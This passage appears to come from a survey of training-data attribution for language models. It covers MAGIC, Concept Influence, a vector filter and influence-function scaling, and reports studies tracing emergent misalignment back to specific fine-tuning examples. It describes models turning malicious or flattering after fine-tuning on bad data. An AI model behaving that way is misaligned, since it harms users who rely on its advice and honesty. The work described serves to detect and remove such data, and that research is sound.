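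MAGIC's near-perfect LDS on Gemma-2B also came from a fine-tuning run. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC on a model with 7 billion weights, whose developers had filtered dangerous biological knowledge out of its pretraining data. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 130 million tokens, mostly from a collection of hazardous material, and scored every token for its effect on a test of biosecurity knowledge. Retraining without the highest-scoring 10% of tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. This single comparison confirms that the top-ranked tokens mattered, but it doesn't test whether MAGIC predicted the size of the effect correctly.

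For many purposes the behaviour to explain is broader than one answer. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replaced the test loss in the influence function with the strength of a concept inside the model. They took a direction $v$ in the model's hidden state that stands for a trait, such as malice, and measured how far the hidden state $a(x;\theta)$ for a test input $x$ points that way. Up to its sign, the influence of a training example $z$ is

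$$\nabla_\theta\big(v\cdot a(x;\theta)\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z).$$

Kowal and colleagues tested this on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad data starts to behave badly in general. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, each half ordinary examples and half harmful ones, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. They then removed the highest-ranked examples, retrained, and had another model rate the answers for malice or flattery. On all four datasets, removing the examples ranked highest by Concept Influence reduced the trait more reliably than removing those ranked highest by ordinary influence functions.

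A much simpler method, the vector filter, takes the dot product of $v$ with the hidden state for each training example and uses no gradients. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds. It sometimes failed completely when the harmful data looked nothing like the trait, as with mathematics solutions with mistakes, but it did best on real conversations from the OpenAssistant collection. The table shows results for Qwen2-7B, with malice rated from 0 to 100.

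| Fine-tuning data | Malice | Instruction following |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 | 38 |
| All conversations | 2.3 | 67 |
| Safest 5% by vector filter | 0.8 | 67 |

The rise in malice was small to begin with, so this is a weak test. Still, it shows that a filter can work well without estimating each example's effect on the weights. Gradients seem most worth computing when the link between the data and the behaviour isn't visible in the text.

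Software can now score models far larger than those in the retraining tests. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) applies influence functions to released OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion weights and their fine-tuning data. On one machine with eight A100 processors, Bergson can compute gradient dot products for a model of 72 billion weights, but can run EK-FAC only for one of 14 billion. Liu and colleagues ran EK-FAC on a 110-billion-weight model with four newer processors, though for just 512 training sequences. The 72- and 110-billion-weight runs tested speed and memory, not whether the scores were right. The largest model retrained in the studies here was Llama-2-13B, which Xia and colleagues used to test data selection. The largest model in a removal test had 8 billion weights, and all the removal tests took data out of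 fine-tuning or very short continued training, not a full pretraining run.
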